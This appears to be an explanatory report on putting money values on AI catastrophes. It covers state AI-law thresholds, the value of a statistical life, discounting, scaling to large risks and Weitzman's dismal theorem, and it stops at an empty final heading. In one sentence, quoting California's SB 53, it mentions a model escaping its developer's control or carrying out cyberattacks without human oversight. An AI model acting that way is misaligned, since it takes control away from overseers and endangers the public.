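# Putting a Money Value on Mass Deaths and Economy-Wide Damage from AI

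## What a cost-benefit analysis of an AI catastrophe has to price

Cost-benefit analysis expresses a policy's costs and benefits in money so that officials can subtract one from the other. Governments use it routinely for matters like air pollution and drinking water. It is harder to apply to AI catastrophes, in which AI systems cause, or help people to cause, mass death or the breakdown of infrastructure that an economy depends on, such as through an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that shuts down power grids. No market sells protection against these events, so analysts have to estimate a price from other evidence.

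### Deaths and dollars in AI law

Three American states have AI laws that refer to both deaths and dollar amounts. California passed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", and all frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

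The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident in which more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or property worth more than $1 billion is lost or damaged. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

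The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the National Law Review. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 lowered the first threshold to 50 people, matching California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Illinois uses the same thresholds. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

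Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per casualty, about twice the $10 million or so that federal agencies generally use for the value of a life, according to Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school. The drafting history suggests that the states did not intend this ratio as an estimate of what a life is worth. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had a threshold of 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million per casualty. Legislators in both states halved the number of people and left the dollar figure alone, which doubled the implied value of a casualty. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that answered opponents' objections. They concern audits, revenue thresholds, penalties and exemptions, not the value of a life.

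The word "or" in the definition is a further obstacle. An incident that kills 49 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither test. At $10 million a death, the total loss is $1.39 billion, which is surely worse than 51 serious injuries with no damage, yet only the injuries would qualify. The definition also treats a serious injury as equal to a death, and 51 deaths as equal to 5 million. This is reasonable in a rule that determines what companies must assess and report. A company that breaks New York's rules faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, regardless of the number of victims. A valuation, however, has to put a figure on every outcome, large or small, and those figures must be on a common scale so that they can be added together.

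### The basic sum

Officials do that adding up in a regulatory impact assessment, which sets out a proposed rule's purpose, the alternatives, and what each option would cost and achieve. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 requires federal agencies to formally analyze the benefits and costs of any regulation likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more. The order matters because Congress has mostly not asked for such analysis. The Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for it, as the EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains, and parts of the Clean Air Act forbid it. The order is still in force, but the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that newer policies, including a January 2025 order telling agencies to repeal ten existing rules for each new one, have substantially changed how it works in practice.

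A policy passes a cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its total costs, because the people who gain could then, in principle, compensate the people who lose and still be better off. They don't have to actually pay that compensation, and the test doesn't account for who gains and who loses, so the EPA treats the test as one of several inputs to a decision.

When the policy is a safeguard against a catastrophe, the benefit is a change in a probability:

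benefit in today's money = (cut in probability × money value of the loss) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the analyst reduces future sums to compare them with present ones, and t is the number of years until the loss would occur. If the danger is spread over many years, the analyst applies the formula to each year and adds the results. The cut in probability is an absolute difference, so a fall from 2% to 1.9% is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001 in the formula.

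### The value of a statistical life

The standard tool for valuing deaths is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. In the EPA's example, 100,000 people are each asked how much they would pay to reduce their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would prevent one death in the group, on average. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, to avoid one death, so its VSL is $10 million. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes how an agency then estimates the number of deaths a rule would prevent and multiplies it by the VSL.

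The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it is. Each of the 100,000 people paid for a slightly safer year, and none of them answered a question about certain death, their own or anyone else's. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk might well give everything they own to escape certain death, and would probably not accept any sum to face it. The $10 million is therefore a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not the price of a named person. The EPA found the phrase "value of a statistical life" so easy to misread that it proposed renaming it "value of mortality risk reduction", with no change to the underlying economics.

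The rate comes from small risks, but the risk from a catastrophe may be large. Charles Jones, the economist Gilson interviewed, points out that at $10 million a life, society should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of one person dying. Society can easily afford that for one person. If everyone faces the same 1% risk at once, the bill is $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States' annual output per person of around $86,000.

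### Discounting

Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, partly because money in hand can earn a return. At a discount rate of 7%, $1 due in ten years is worth about 51 cents today, since 1 ÷ 1.07^10 is about 0.51. At 3%, it is worth about 74 cents.

Those two rates come from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. A 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and started from 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the late 2160s, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

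The discount rate alone can determine whether a safety measure passes a cost-benefit test. In an invented example, a measure costs $6 billion today and lowers the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic ten years from now from 2% to 1.9%. The epidemic would kill a million people. The measure therefore avoids an expected 1,000 deaths (0.001 × 1,000,000), worth $10 billion at $10 million each. Discounted at 3%, that benefit is worth $7.4 billion today, and the measure passes. At 7%, it is worth $5.1 billion, and the measure fails.

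### Which losses go into the sum

The invented epidemic only killed people. A real catastrophe would do several kinds of harm, and each needs its own method.

A cost-benefit analysis counts each death at the value of a statistical life (VSL). Injuries need a separate figure, normally a fraction of the VSL that depends on how severe and lasting they are. The state laws, by contrast, count a serious injury the same as a death. For damaged property, the natural starting point is the cost of repair or replacement.

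Lost output is the fall in the production of goods and services that an event causes, usually measured by GDP. It is easy to confuse with property damage, but for AI the two could differ greatly. If a cyberattack corrupted the control software of a regional power grid, engineers might restore the software for a few million dollars, while factories, shops and hospitals over a wide area stood idle or ran short, and the lost production could run to billions. The statutes' $1 billion test covers damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible, and does not list lost production separately. On a plain reading, such an attack could therefore fall short of the threshold while costing far more than $1 billion. New York's and California's statutes also exclude falls in the value of equity.

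That last rule helps prevent double counting, whether or not the legislators intended it to. A company's share price is roughly a forecast of its profits. When an attack wrecks a factory, the share price drops because the factory will produce less, so an analyst who adds up the wrecked building, the missing production and the fall in the shares counts much the same loss three times. Deaths and output overlap in a similar way. What people will pay to stay alive already reflects the income they expect to earn and enjoy, so adding each victim's lost wages to the VSL counts those wages twice. The disruption that the deaths cause for everybody else is a further loss and should be included.

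The loss of future generations is a harm of a different kind, and it arises in full only if humanity dies out or never recovers. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explains the difference with a standard formula for social welfare in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026):

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

W is expected welfare, summed over all future time. The term u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, and e^(−ρt) discounts it at the rate ρ. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or a pandemic lowers c for some years before it recovers. Extinction sets S to 0 permanently, so every later term in the sum is zero.

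An analyst may still leave those later terms out for respectable reasons, one of which is moral. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist, so extinction is terrible for those it kills but does no harm to people who are never born. The total view counts every worthwhile life that would have followed as part of the loss. Leigh leans towards the total view, finding it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. But an agency cannot resolve this old dispute in a regulatory impact assessment.

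The VSL is also hard to apply to future generations, because it rests on what living people will pay, and people who do not yet exist cannot answer a survey or buy a safer car. An analyst who includes them must choose a value on their behalf and then a discount rate, which almost entirely determines the result. At 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now, a conclusion that Leigh expects most people to reject. At a rate near zero, future lives dominate the calculation instead. Leigh cites an estimate that the people still to come could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. With that many lives counted, a cut in extinction risk too small to detect would justify almost any expense, and analysts could no longer use the calculation to distinguish good safety measures from poor ones.

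Leaving out future generations also makes the test harder to pass, assuming their lives would be good on the whole. If a measure's benefits to people alive today exceed its cost, people on both sides of the philosophical argument can support it. If those benefits fall short, the argument has to be addressed, because the measure might pass once future people are counted.

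## Wage and survey studies behind the value of a statistical life

Small reductions in the risk of death have no market price of their own, so economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) indirectly. They infer it from choices people have made, most often from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, or they ask people in surveys.

### Wage studies

A roofer is more likely to die at work than a bookkeeper. If two jobs were alike in every other way, an employer would have to pay more to fill the dangerous one, and the difference would show how much money workers want in return for the extra risk. Real jobs differ in many ways at once, so economists use a regression, a statistical method that estimates how pay varies with one feature of a job while holding others constant:

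ln(w_i) = α + βp_i + γX_i + ε_i

Here w_i is the yearly pay of worker i and p_i is the death rate in that worker's job. X_i is everything else the economist can measure, such as education, experience, region and union membership, and ε_i is the part of pay that the equation doesn't explain. The economist wants to estimate β, the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more unit of risk.

Suppose p counts yearly deaths per 100,000 workers, average pay is $60,000, and β comes out at 0.002. One more death per 100,000 then goes with 0.2% more pay, or $120 a year. Across 100,000 workers that makes $12 million in extra pay for one extra death:

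VSL = β × average pay × 100,000 = 0.002 × $60,000 × 100,000 = $12 million

The regression has to separate a 0.2% difference in pay from every other cause of wage differences. If β were 0.001, the VSL would be $6 million.

Several biases can easily cause an error of that size. Dangerous jobs are often dirty and noisy too, and they cause injuries as well as deaths. If X leaves those features out, β includes the pay for putting up with them, and the VSL is too high. Differences in workers' ability make β too low, because people who can command high pay tend to take some of it as safer work, which makes dangerous jobs look badly paid for reasons unrelated to risk. Economists also seldom know the risk in a particular worker's job, so they use the average for an industry or occupation. Random errors of this kind usually pull β towards zero. Finally, journals prefer to publish clear positive results,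 which inflates the average published estimate.

Even a perfect regression would only describe people in paid work who know their risks and have other jobs to choose from. It would also measure the payment workers accept for more danger, whereas a safety rule reduces danger at a cost. The economist James Broughel notes in *Rethinking the Value of Life* that a rational worker should put roughly the same price on both, but that behavioural biases can make the two prices differ.

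### Surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems because a researcher can ask anyone, including retired people, about any risk. But the money is hypothetical, and people find it hard to think about very small probabilities.

The clearest symptom is that survey answers vary too little with the size of the risk. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk should pay close to $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, since the second risk is ten times as large and neither sum strains an ordinary budget. In many surveys, people offer more for the larger reduction, but far less than ten times as much. If the average answer rises only to $200, the same people's answers give a VSL of $10 million for the smaller reduction and $2 million for the larger one, so the researcher's choice of question changes the result fivefold. Careful researchers check for this by asking different groups about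 different risk reductions and comparing the answers.

Wage studies and surveys both have faults, and one response is to pool their estimates. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) draws on more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. Its 2012 predecessor used only surveys. The new base values rest on about 2,400 estimates from 2009 to 2023. They average between $7.1 million and $8.5 million for high-income countries and for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Britain and Australia.

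### Official figures

American agencies use higher values, and each chooses its own. The White House's Circular A-4 mentions a range of $1 million to $10 million from academic studies but does not recommend a particular figure, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million in 2025 prices. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million, also in 2025 prices, for deaths avoided in 2026 (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) reported that the EPA's figure was roughly $11.7 million in January 2026, but did not give a price year.

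The Department of Transportation and HHS figures are close because the departments started from similar numbers and updated them in the same way. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set a value of $9.1 million for 2012. HHS commissioned a review of the research whose midpoint was $9.0 million in 2013 prices. Both departments then adjusted for inflation and real income growth, which raised HHS's figure by about 55%. An agency that starts from other studies or adjusts differently for income gets a different VSL.

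The agreement between the two departments shouldn't be mistaken for precision. HHS also publishes a low value of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million, and a range that wide can change a decision. The invented safeguard from the previous section cost $6 billion and avoided 1,000 expected deaths ten years from now. Its benefit in today's money depends on which official value the analyst picks:

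| VSL | Benefit at a 3% discount rate | Benefit at a 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million (HHS, low) | $4.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| $11.7 million (EPA) | $8.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| $14.1 million (HHS, central) | $10.5 billion | $7.2 billion |
| $21.5 million (HHS, high) | $16.0 billion | $10.9 billion |

At 7%, the safeguard narrowly fails with the EPA's value and passes with HHS's central one.

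### Adjusting for income and between countries

Richer people pay more for safety, because they have more to spend. Economists describe how much more with an income elasticity, η, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. To carry a VSL from place A to place B, an analyst scales it by relative income:

VSL_B = VSL_A × (income_B ÷ income_A)^η

The same formula can project a VSL into future years. HHS assumes an elasticity of 1 and expects real earnings to grow by 1.117% a year, so its central VSL reaches $15.6 million in 2035, in 2025 prices. This growth offsets part of the discounting. Over ten years it adds about 12% to the value of each death avoided, which raises the EPA entry in the table from $5.9 billion to $6.6 billion and changes the safeguard's result from failing to passing.

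The elasticity matters far more between countries, because income gaps are so large. If a country has a quarter of the income of one whose VSL is $8 million, an elasticity of 1 gives it a VSL of $2 million, and an elasticity of 1.5 gives it $1 million. The OECD recommends scaling by GDP per head and then testing other elasticities. Its average VSL for low- and middle-income countries is about $1 million. Estimates for individual countries vary much more. Broughel cites a 2017 study by Viscusi and Masterman that put the VSL at around $100,000 in Ethiopia and more than $16 million in Norway.

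Those low figures are also the least certain. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) observes that economists know less about what people in poorer countries would pay to reduce their risk of death. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) offers interim values until the World Health Organization updates its methods, and these values also rely on extrapolation.

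A local VSL makes sense for a national road-safety budget, because the people who gain from the spending are broadly the people who pay for it. It is harder to justify for an epidemic that crosses borders. Taken literally, the Viscusi and Masterman figures would make one death in Norway count for as much as 160 in Ethiopia, even if neither population caused the disaster. The OECD's default for policies that affect several countries is still to use each country's own value, though it accepts a common one in some situations, such as within the European Union. Pega and colleagues want analysts to show separately who gains and who pays, which leaves the total unchanged but lets officials see what drives it.

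### Life years, and old and young victims

With a single VSL, the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old have the same value. The value of a statistical life year (VSLY) is the value of one expected year of life, so under this measure a death counts for more when it takes away more years.

HHS derives its VSLY by dividing its VSL of $14.1 million by discounted remaining life expectancy. The studies behind the VSL describe people aged 40 on average, and an American of that age can expect to live another 40.7 years. Discounted at 3%, those years are equivalent to 23.1 years today, which gives a VSLY of about $611,000. At 7%, they are equivalent to 13.7 years, and the VSLY rises to $1.03 million. A higher discount rate raises the VSLY because the same VSL is divided by fewer discounted years. With no discounting, the VSLY would be about $346,000.

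This method assumes that the VSL is the sum of equally valuable years. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, has also estimated the value of a discounted year directly from labour-market data. His abstract, reprinted in Solum (2026), *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, reports that the direct method gives larger values than division does. Using death rates by industry and occupation, Viscusi puts the VSLY at $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3% discount rate. Death rates adjusted for age give somewhat lower figures, and a 10% rate more than doubles the value.

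As a rough illustration of that range, suppose a child would have lived another 70 years and an old person another 10. Discounted at 3%, those spans become 29.1 and 8.5 years. The child's death then counts as $17 million to $23 million, and the old person's as $5 million to $7 million. The child loses seven times as many years, but discounting reduces the ratio to about 3.5. The choice between VSL and VSLY therefore matters most when a disaster strikes one age group harder, as many epidemics do. If the victims are a cross-section of the population, the two methods give fairly similar totals, since the average American is close to 40.

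Broughel points out that there is little or no evidence that people will pay the same amount for each extra year they expect to live. Viscusi's paper also reports how the values vary with age, so a single average leaves out some of his results.

Officials have mostly used one VSL for everybody, and their attempts to vary it by age have gone badly. Under George W. Bush, the EPA tried a lower value for people over 65, which critics called a "senior death discount". In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value for children. It returned to a single VSL on 24 February 2026, after finding that the higher value caused legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026). The OECD advises against adjusting for age. It also advises against adjusting for the type of risk, a question that also arises when many people die in one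 event. Circular A-4 keeps the VSL the same for all ages but suggests that agencies consider presenting life-year figures beside it.

### Circular A-4 and deaths abroad

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force again because the White House's ten-for-one order (2025) directed the budget office to reinstate it in place of the 2023 revision. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programs.

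Circular A-4's 3% discount rate approximates what savers earn on government bonds after inflation, and its 7% rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private capital. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, critics of the switch object that the federal Regulatory Right-to-Know Act requires peer review of such guidance, and that nearly ten months after the order the administration had not called for any.

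For a worldwide catastrophe, the more important difference between the two versions concerns people outside the United States. Under the 2003 text, agencies should focus on benefits and costs to American citizens and residents and report effects beyond the border separately. The 2023 revision explained when agencies could consider global effects, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025, a month before the budget office withdrew it.

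Blomquist argues for limiting the main analysis to US citizens and residents, but allows that Americans might, out of self-interest, be willing to pay for a policy of counting foreign benefits if it made international agreements more likely. The value of that policy would depend on uncertain negotiations and on whether other countries complied.

Suppose the invented epidemic's million deaths fall evenly across the world. About 4% of humanity lives in the United States, so some 40,000 of the victims are American. The safeguard lowers the probability of the epidemic by 0.1 percentage points and so avoids 40 expected American deaths, worth $564 million at HHS's central value before discounting. Counting all the victims at that value raises the figure to $14.1 billion. The safeguard's $6 billion cost falls between these two figures. The decision about whose deaths belong in the main total has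 a much larger effect than the choice of VSL or discount rate.

### The EPA's decision on soot and ozone

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles (soot) and ozone. The change came with a rule on emissions from combustion turbines. The agency would still estimate emissions, but it would count only the costs to industry in money. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) quotes Mary Rice, a Harvard lung specialist, who worried about the effects on health.

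The decision matters well beyond turbines, because preventing deaths from these two pollutants has accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for decades. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) make this point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* and respond to each of the agency's reasons. Hubbell previously led the EPA team that built its software for estimating these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work, but he also knows the methods well.

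The EPA's main reason was uncertainty. It argued that single figures had led the public to overestimate how well the agency understood the health effects, and said it would wait "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling". Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA has published ranges alongside its central estimates for decades, that several scientific panels reviewed the methods, and that under Circular A-4 agencies should report the full range of possible outcomes, even when that range is wide. They also note that costs were treated differently, since the turbine analysis discussed the uncertainty in costs for six lines and still reported them in dollars.

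Another reason was that the EPA questioned whether benefits are real once the air meets the national standard. Its critics answer that the standard is a policy choice, not a level below which nobody is harmed, and that most experts the EPA consulted saw no safe threshold. The agency also objected to counting the benefits of reducing soot and ozone when a rule targets another pollutant. Hubbell and Krupnick regard these as benefits like any other. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974 was meant to save fuel but also saved lives, and they see no reason to ignore that benefit.

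The critics have the stronger argument about uncertainty. When an agency leaves a benefit out of a dollar total, it in effect values that benefit at zero, which is less defensible than an uncertain positive estimate. The same problem arose in March, when McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, found that the administration's claimed savings from ending greenhouse-gas rules for vehicles left out the rules' benefits entirely. By one of the EPA's own calculations, ending the rules could cost billions of dollars.

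The EPA's stated doubts mostly concern the link between pollution and deaths, not the dollar value of preventing a death. The equivalent link is the weakest part of the case for safeguards against an AI catastrophe. Researchers have studied fine particles for decades, with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal money, but nobody has comparable evidence on how much a given AI rule lowers the chance of an engineered epidemic. An agency that applied the EPA's new standard to such a rule would count developers' compliance costs but no benefits.

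### Broughel's objection to willingness to pay

Broughel accepts for the sake of argument that the deaths are real, but questions whether willingness to pay is the right way to value them, since what a person would give up to stay alive can differ greatly from what those resources are worth to everyone else. His central example is a dying billionaire with no heirs who would spend everything he has on a few more hours of life. He argues that willingness to pay implies society should be ready to spend billions on those hours too, although the same money could save hundreds of other people for much longer.

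He adds three complaints. People pay more to rescue a known child from a well than to save an unknown person, even though both use the same resources. The VSL also rises as people get richer, so an official could always do better by investing the money and saving lives later, when each is valued more highly. Finally, the VSL ignores what future generations would pay.

Broughel would instead value a death by the money saved by preventing it, which is roughly the productive capital the person would have added. He treats lost earnings as an upper limit on this amount in most cases, because an employer can usually hire somebody else. His approach gives far lower figures than the VSL. He cites an estimate of $421,000 for the average American's "human capital", about a twentieth of a typical VSL. For retired people the figure can be negative, since they consume more than they produce. Broughel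 concludes that soot may therefore save money on balance by killing old people, which he acknowledges is an ethical dilemma as well as an economic one.

The standard answer is that production matters because it improves people's lives, so counting only production confuses the means with the end. A retired woman's life is worth a great deal to her, as she shows whenever she spends her own money on safety. Defenders such as the economist Michael Jones-Lee, whom Broughel quotes, hold that public decisions should reflect the preferences of the people they affect. The billionaire is also a poor test, because he faces near-certain death and has no other use for his money. The VSL measures what ordinary people pay for small changes in risk when they also have to pay for rent and food, and agencies apply an average of those amounts.

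The argument about endless delay holds only if the VSL grows at least as fast as the discount rate, as Broughel says. HHS expects the VSL to grow 1.117% a year and discounts at 3% or 7%, so the problem does not arise under current guidance. It could have arisen under the 2023 revision, whose discount rate eventually fell to 1.1%.

His point about future generations is harder to dismiss, but his alternative doesn't work well for mass deaths. It gives low values because somebody else can take a dead worker's job. That is true when workers die one at a time, but if an epidemic kills millions, many of the people who could have replaced them die too.

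## How far values for small risks can be scaled up to large ones

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from studies of small risks, and multiplying it by a country's whole population gives more than the country could pay. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion, more than 100 times what the United States produces in a year. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2019) uses a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and gets a total of about $3,000 trillion for the American population, while the country's GDP over the next 40 years has a present value of about $800 trillion. The paper concludes that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay when many lives are at stake.

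But $3.4 quadrillion is the price of saving every American from certain death, which no proposed safeguard does. In the EPA's example, 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Suppose the danger is instead a single event with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all of them. The expected number of deaths is still one, and each person's risk is the same, so anyone who cares only about their own survival would still pay $100. The change in each person's risk has to be small for the VSL to apply, but the number of people who would die together can be as large as the population.

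Realistic measures against global catastrophes usually meet that condition. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider measures that lower the probability of an event killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures lower each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say willingness-to-pay studies often use a change of 0.01 points, so the VSL has to be applied to a change five or six times as large. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth $5,500 to each person and $1.9 trillion to the whole country. That sum is huge but affordable, at about 6% of a year's output.

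### Large changes in one person's risk

The VSL becomes less reliable as each person's risk grows, because people have limited money and each dollar they give up hurts more than the last. A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a person with resources c has utility, the economist's measure of wellbeing, of

u(c) = b − 1/c

and that death has a utility of zero. The constant b determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, is 2 in this model.

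The VSL is the utility of being alive divided by the utility of one more dollar:

VSL = u(c) ÷ u′(c) = (b − 1/c) × c² = c(bc − 1)

Let v be the VSL divided by the person's resources, so that v = bc − 1. Someone with a probability p of dying has an expected utility of (1 − p)u(c). If w is the largest share of their resources they would pay to remove the risk, then paying it leaves them exactly as well off as before:

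b − 1/(c(1 − w)) = (1 − p)(b − 1/c)

Multiplying both sides by c and replacing bc with v + 1 gives

w = pv ÷ (1 + pv)

When p is small, the denominator of this fraction is close to 1, and the payment is almost exactly p times the VSL. As p grows, the payment falls further below p times the VSL, and it never exceeds what the person has.

With a VSL of $10 million and lifetime resources of $2 million, v is 5. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth about $95,000, close to the $100,000 that simple scaling gives. Avoiding a 10% risk is worth about $667,000, whereas simple scaling gives $1 million. The person would pay $1.67 million, a sixth of the VSL, to escape certain death.

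The result also depends on which resources people can draw on. If they can use only one year's income of $100,000, v is 100 and avoiding the 1% risk is worth $50,000, half the simple figure. One person can borrow and spread the payment over a lifetime. A country can do so to some extent by borrowing abroad, but if the whole world faces the danger at once, it has no outside lender. The lifetime figure therefore suits a safeguard that governments can pay for over decades, and the one-year figure suits an emergency.

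So far the person has been paying to remove a risk. An analyst could instead ask how much money the person would demand to accept it. In the same model, the compensation as a share of resources is

a = pv ÷ (1 − p(1 + v))

The two amounts are almost equal for small risks and very different for large ones:

| Risk of death | Simple scaling | Payment to remove it, $2 million of resources | Compensation to accept it, $2 million of resources | Payment to remove it, $100,000 of resources | Compensation to accept it, $100,000 of resources |
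|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055% | $5,500 | $5,480 | $5,520 | $5,210 | $5,820 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 | $50,000 | No sum is enough |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 | $2.5 million | $91,000 | No sum is enough |

A person can't pay more than they have to avoid a risk, but they can demand any amount to accept one. Because extra money becomes less and less useful, and utility in this model can never rise above b, no amount of money is enough to make a risk above a certain level worth taking. That level is 16.7% for the person with $2 million and just under 1% for the person with $100,000.

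Broughel's remark that a rational worker should put roughly the same price on an increase in danger as on an equal decrease therefore holds only for small risks. Martin and Pindyck write that people would pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but people could not afford this if the VSL were seven times their lifetime consumption. They would, however, demand much more than the VSL as compensation for accepting certain death.

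The choice between the two amounts depends on who has a right to what. If a government taxes people to reduce a danger that already exists, the payment is the natural measure. If a company wants to deploy an AI system that exposes the public to a new danger, there is a good argument for using the compensation, since the public never agreed to the risk. Agencies can ignore the difference when they regulate drinking water, where the risks are small, but at a 10% risk, using the compensation instead of the payment nearly quadruples the result.

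Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, and the first part of a reduction is worth more than the last. For a person with $2 million of resources, removing a 10% risk of death is worth $667,000, and halving it is worth $417,000, which is more than half as much. The person is richer when paying for the first half of the reduction. The risk is also higher then, so they have less reason to keep money they may not live to spend, which economists call the "dead anyway" effect. An analyst who values a partial safeguard as a proportional share of a complete one will therefore undervalue it.

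### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These calculations assume a known probability. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, examined what happens when analysts must infer from limited evidence how bad the worst outcomes could be. He was writing about global warming, but his argument applies more generally.

His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future. Weitzman calculates how much people would give up now for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future:

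E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

Here β reflects people's preference for having things sooner, and η is relative risk aversion. An extra unit of consumption is worth more in a poorer future. If η is 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable.

If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, E[M] is finite, because the probability of an extreme collapse shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit grows. In practice analysts have to estimate the spread, and allowing for errors in the estimate turns the bell curve into a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink much more slowly.

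For instance, the density of the distribution might fall with the tenth power of the size of the collapse, measured in logarithms. A collapse to 10^−20 of today's consumption is twice as large on that scale as a collapse to 10^−10, so its density is about 1,000 times lower. But an extra unit of consumption is worth 10^20 times as much. The expected value is therefore infinite, and it remains so with any finite amount of data.

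People would die long before consumption fell that far, so Weitzman sets a floor, D, at the consumption needed to survive. He derives it from what he calls a "VSL-like parameter", the rate at which a society would trade consumption against the risk of losing civilisation. With η at 2, his utility function is the one from the previous example with b equal to 1/D, and the floor as a share of today's consumption is 1 ÷ (1 + the parameter). The floor is about 1% if the parameter is 100 times yearly consumption, which is roughly the ordinary VSL, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times.

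Weitzman's dismal theorem concerns E[M], the expected amount of consumption people would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. It states that E[M] grows without limit as a parameter resembling the value of a statistical life (VSL) grows. Weitzman suspects that the ordinary VSL is much too low to use for a whole civilisation, and thinks any estimate of the right value will be accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

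The earlier payment formula illustrates how much such an error matters. If there is a 0.01% chance of losing everything, a society with a parameter of 100 would give up about 1% of a year's resources to remove the risk, and one with a parameter of 1,000 would give up 9%. At a 1% chance, the shares rise to 50% and 91%.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010) describes these as conditions on both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Where they hold, he accepts that economists cannot apply standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis.

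Weitzman argues that putting a limit on the possible loss only replaces infinity with a very large number, which depends on where the analyst happens to set the limit. He makes an exception when there is strong prior knowledge of how much damage is possible.

A calculation confined to people alive today comes close to that exception. The victims cannot outnumber the world's population, and none of them can pay more than they have, so the result is finite without an arbitrary cut-off. The other part of Weitzman's argument still applies, because the result depends heavily on the probability and on v, and nobody has observations of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability. A large result doesn't require the theorem. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh notes that Charles Jones's estimates of how much to spend on AI safety point in the same direction without relying on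 it.

### Several catastrophes at once

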